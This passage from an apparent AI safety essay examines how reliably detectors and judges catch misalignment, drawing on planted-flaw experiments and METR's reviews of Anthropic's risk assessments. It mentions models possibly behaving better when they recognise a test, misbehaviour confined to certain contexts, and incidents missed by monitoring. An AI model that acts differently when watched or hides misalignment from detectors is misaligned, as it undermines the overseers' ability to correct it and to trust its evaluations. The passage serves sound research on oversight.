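A researcher sets the dose of a graded judge before training, but a natural judge's error rate can drift as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge without reference answers that accepted 32% of wrong answers from a weak model and 83% from a stronger one, although the judge itself had not changed.

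Plotting detection against severity instead of dose deals with this for the judge, but not for a detector that drifts too. A detector that looks for wrong answers does the same task as that judge, and it may miss far more when a stronger policy writes them. Last year's policy and this year's could have the same severity, with 10% of answers wrong, while the detector's miss rate rose from 32% to 83%.

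False alarm rates can shift too. The same judge rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% to the easiest quarter. A detector with those error rates, calibrated on easy questions, would wrongly flag about half the correct answers to hard ones. The best available remedy is to repeat the calibration for each new policy, using controls that answer questions of the same difficulty. This takes a lot of work but is straightforward, and crack inspectors face a similar problem when the material changes.

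It is even harder to know whether thresholds from small models hold for large ones. Wong and colleagues warn that larger models may behave in more sophisticated ways during training, and that probes may be harder to fit to them. Hollinsworth and colleagues varied a judge's blind spot for models of up to 405 billion parameters, so graded experiments are possible at that scale. But most of the evidence on planted flaws comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and there is no established rule for extrapolating from them to larger models.

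Most experiments also plant one bias at a time, while a developer's judge probably has several, so a threshold could be too pessimistic. In the worked example of a detection curve, the detector flagged 20% of policies whose flaw appeared in 2% of outputs, which corresponds to a d′ of 0.80. If a policy had three such flaws and their effects on the detector's score added up, d′ would be 2.4 and the detector would flag about 78% of such policies. But the effects may not add up, since the other two flaws wouldn't raise the score of a detector that looks for only one, and one flaw might even make another look normal. Researchers could test this by planting two biases in the same judge and comparing the result with each bias alone.

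### Kinds of flaw that nobody thought to plant

Repeating the calibration can't cover a flaw that nobody has imagined. Suppose a detector catches 90% of severe flaws of the planted kinds, and 30% of severe natural flaws are of other kinds. If the detector also catches all the flaws of other kinds, its overall detection rate is 93%. If it flags them only as often as it flags controls, at 5%, the overall rate is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 64.5%. Tests on planted flaws can't show which figure is closer to the true rate, and the 30% is also a guess.

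Researchers can partly answer this question by holding back one kind of planted flaw while developing the detector, then testing on it. If detection falls from 90% to 40% on the new kind, they have some idea of how badly the detector handles flaws it wasn't developed on. But the same researchers devised the held-back kind, so it may resemble the other planted flaws more than an unplanted flaw would.

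Developers already rely on detectors whose sensitivity nobody knows. In March, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but disagreed mainly with "the sensitivity of the alignment assessment". The model might have recognised that it was being tested and behaved better. The assessment had also missed some mild misbehaviour that was found elsewhere, which suggested to the reviewers that similar behaviour remained undetected.

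METR added that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. The fourth incident that Anthropic later found involved an early version of the same model. It happened in January, before the review, and nobody noticed it until August. It doesn't contradict the review, because it took place in a security test and not in public use. But it shows why a lack of known incidents is weak evidence when nobody knows how many a search would miss.

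Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers later models and concludes that severe, pervasive misalignment that has gone unnoticed is "very unlikely". Some of its support comes from experience with "adversarially-designed training processes", which requires the same inference from deliberate flaws to accidental ones. On that evidence alone, Anthropic calls such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely". The report lists as a limitation that misalignment confined to certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. The refusals of Yue and Vance's policies are a small, harmless example of a flaw confined to one context.

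In October, three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examined that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal version of the report.

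Their doubt matters because the value of a clean result depends on the detector's miss rate. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being severely misaligned before testing, and a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate raises no alarm. The chance falls to 0.6% if the detector misses 5% of severely misaligned models, to 5.5% if it misses 50%, and to 9.5% if it misses 90%. A developer who doesn't know the miss rate can't tell which of these figures applies.

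Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That reason will weaken as models become more capable, and the case for safety will then depend more on detectors whose miss rates nobody has measured.
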